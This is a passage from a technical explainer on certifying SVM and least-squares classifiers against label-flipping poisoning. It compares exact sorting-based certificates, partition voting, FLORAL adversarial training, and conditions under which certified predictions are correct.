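For an SVM without a constant term, a large enough λ keeps w so short that y(w·x) stays below 1 for every training example, whatever the labels. Every example then exerts its full pull, and w is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction at x is the sign of

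Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Flipping label i reverses the sign of only one term, so the adversary's best attack is to flip the labels whose terms most favour the current prediction. The learner can sort the terms to find exactly how many flips are needed to change that prediction.

In the eight-point picture, any λ above 4.125 is large enough. Suppose (3, 1) is marked −1 and the learner wants to classify (1, 1), which the maximum-margin SVM got wrong. The sum is 14, so the prediction is +1. The largest term in its favour is 4, so one flip can lower the sum by at most 8, to 6. If the adversary flipped at most one label, the learner would have predicted +1 from the clean labels too.

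The same sorting works for least squares, with the weights αᵢ in place of xᵢ·x. A least-squares classifier with a fixed λ can therefore be certified without smoothing. Sorting also gives an exact answer, while the Chernoff calculation gives only a lower bound.

#### What the exact certificates showed

On CIFAR-10, the 2026 paper used the kernel of an infinitely wide network without non-linear activation, which amounts to a linear classifier on fixed features. With strongly regularised least squares, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 flips and 1,200 parts gave 82.

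The comparison behind the 26.5% uses the same type of voter throughout. Levine and Feizi's own vote of 1,000 linear classifiers had a median of 392 on CIFAR-10, well above 219, even though they counted misclassified images as having no certificate and the 2026 paper excluded them from its median. The new result therefore shows that many parts are a poor choice for heavily regularised voters, but it doesn't show that ten parts beat the best earlier defence.

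With weak regularisation, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. A weakly regularised voter may change after one flip however many labels it has, so with more parts the adversary has to attack more voters. The number of flips needed to change a heavily regularised voter is proportional to the size of its part. Dividing the data further then gives more voters but makes each one easier to change, and the two effects roughly cancel.

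A single classifier trained on all the data often did better than any vote. On CIFAR-10, one heavily regularised SVM still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas the old calculation cannot certify a vote of 1,000 parts against more than 500 flips. On the digits 1 and 7, single least-squares classifiers kept a certified accuracy near 80% at the number of flips where the best vote had fallen to zero. However, the user can no longer tune λ freely for accuracy. The researchers found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive in the range of λ that the sorting method allows.

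### Training against flips without a certificate

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* presents FLORAL, a method that is also meant to make predictions hard to change by flipping labels, but it offers no proof for any single prediction. FLORAL trains an SVM in rounds. In each round, it finds the examples that most influence the current boundary, flips the labels of a random selection of them, and takes one training step on the altered data. It then restores the observed labels before making a new selection in the next round.

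The researchers tested FLORAL with RBF kernels, whose boundaries can curve. On an artificial data set with two features, its final accuracy was 96.6% with clean labels and 76.8% after an attack on 25% of them. An ordinary SVM scored 96.8% and 71.7%. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored 86.4% and the SVM 85.8%, and with 10% flipped their scores were equal. Most of the resistance on the reviews therefore came from the SVM and its features, not from the adversarial training. These tests do not show how FLORAL would work with a linear boundary.

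### When a stable prediction is also correct

The always-negative classifier would have a perfect certificate, yet it is wrong on every positive example. Levine and Feizi's classifier for the digits 1 and 7 has a milder form of this defect. All its predictions share one certificate, so the 4.5% that are wrong are also stable against 5,952 label flips.

A wrong prediction can be certified even when the training data are separable. Suppose 100 training examples are all positive and correctly labelled, with 90 at (1, 0) and ten at (−0.5, 1). All of them lie on the positive side of the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 0. But the heavily regularised SVM gives (−0.5, 1) a sum of −32.5 and classifies it as negative. Flipping a label at (1, 0) raises that sum by 1, and flipping one at (−0.5, 1) lowers it. An adversary would need 33 flips to correct the mistake, so the wrong prediction is certified against up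 to 32 flips.

The missing condition is that the learner fits every label whenever some hyperplane can, as the maximum-margin SVM does. If the clean labels are separable, such a learner trained on them would reproduce them all. A certificate for k flips shows that the learner makes the same prediction from the observed labels as from the clean ones, so its prediction at a certified training point must be the clean label. The certificate only needs to cover label sets that a hyperplane can fit, since the clean set is one of these.

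New points need one more condition, because several hyperplanes may fit the clean labels and disagree elsewhere. A sufficient condition is that the new point is a weighted average of training points whose clean labels the learner has already proved to be all positive or all negative. Every hyperplane that fits the clean labels then puts the new point on the same side as those training points. More generally, the new point must lie in the agreement region that Balcan and colleagues defined, where every hyperplane within the flip budget predicts the same label.

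Without these conditions, a user can still bound the average error. If a learner is wrong on 5% of new points when trained on clean data, and 90% of its predictions from the observed labels have certificates for k flips, then at most 5.6% of the certified predictions are wrong. The user has to get the clean error from another source, such as a small set of trusted labels, and the bound does not identify which predictions are wrong.

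Large certificates are in tension with proofs of correctness. Heavy regularisation and votes over many parts make predictions stable by giving each label little influence, so they can also override correct labels. A learner that fits every label it can will follow a false label near the boundary, as the maximum-margin SVM did at (3, 1), so it can certify fewer predictions there.
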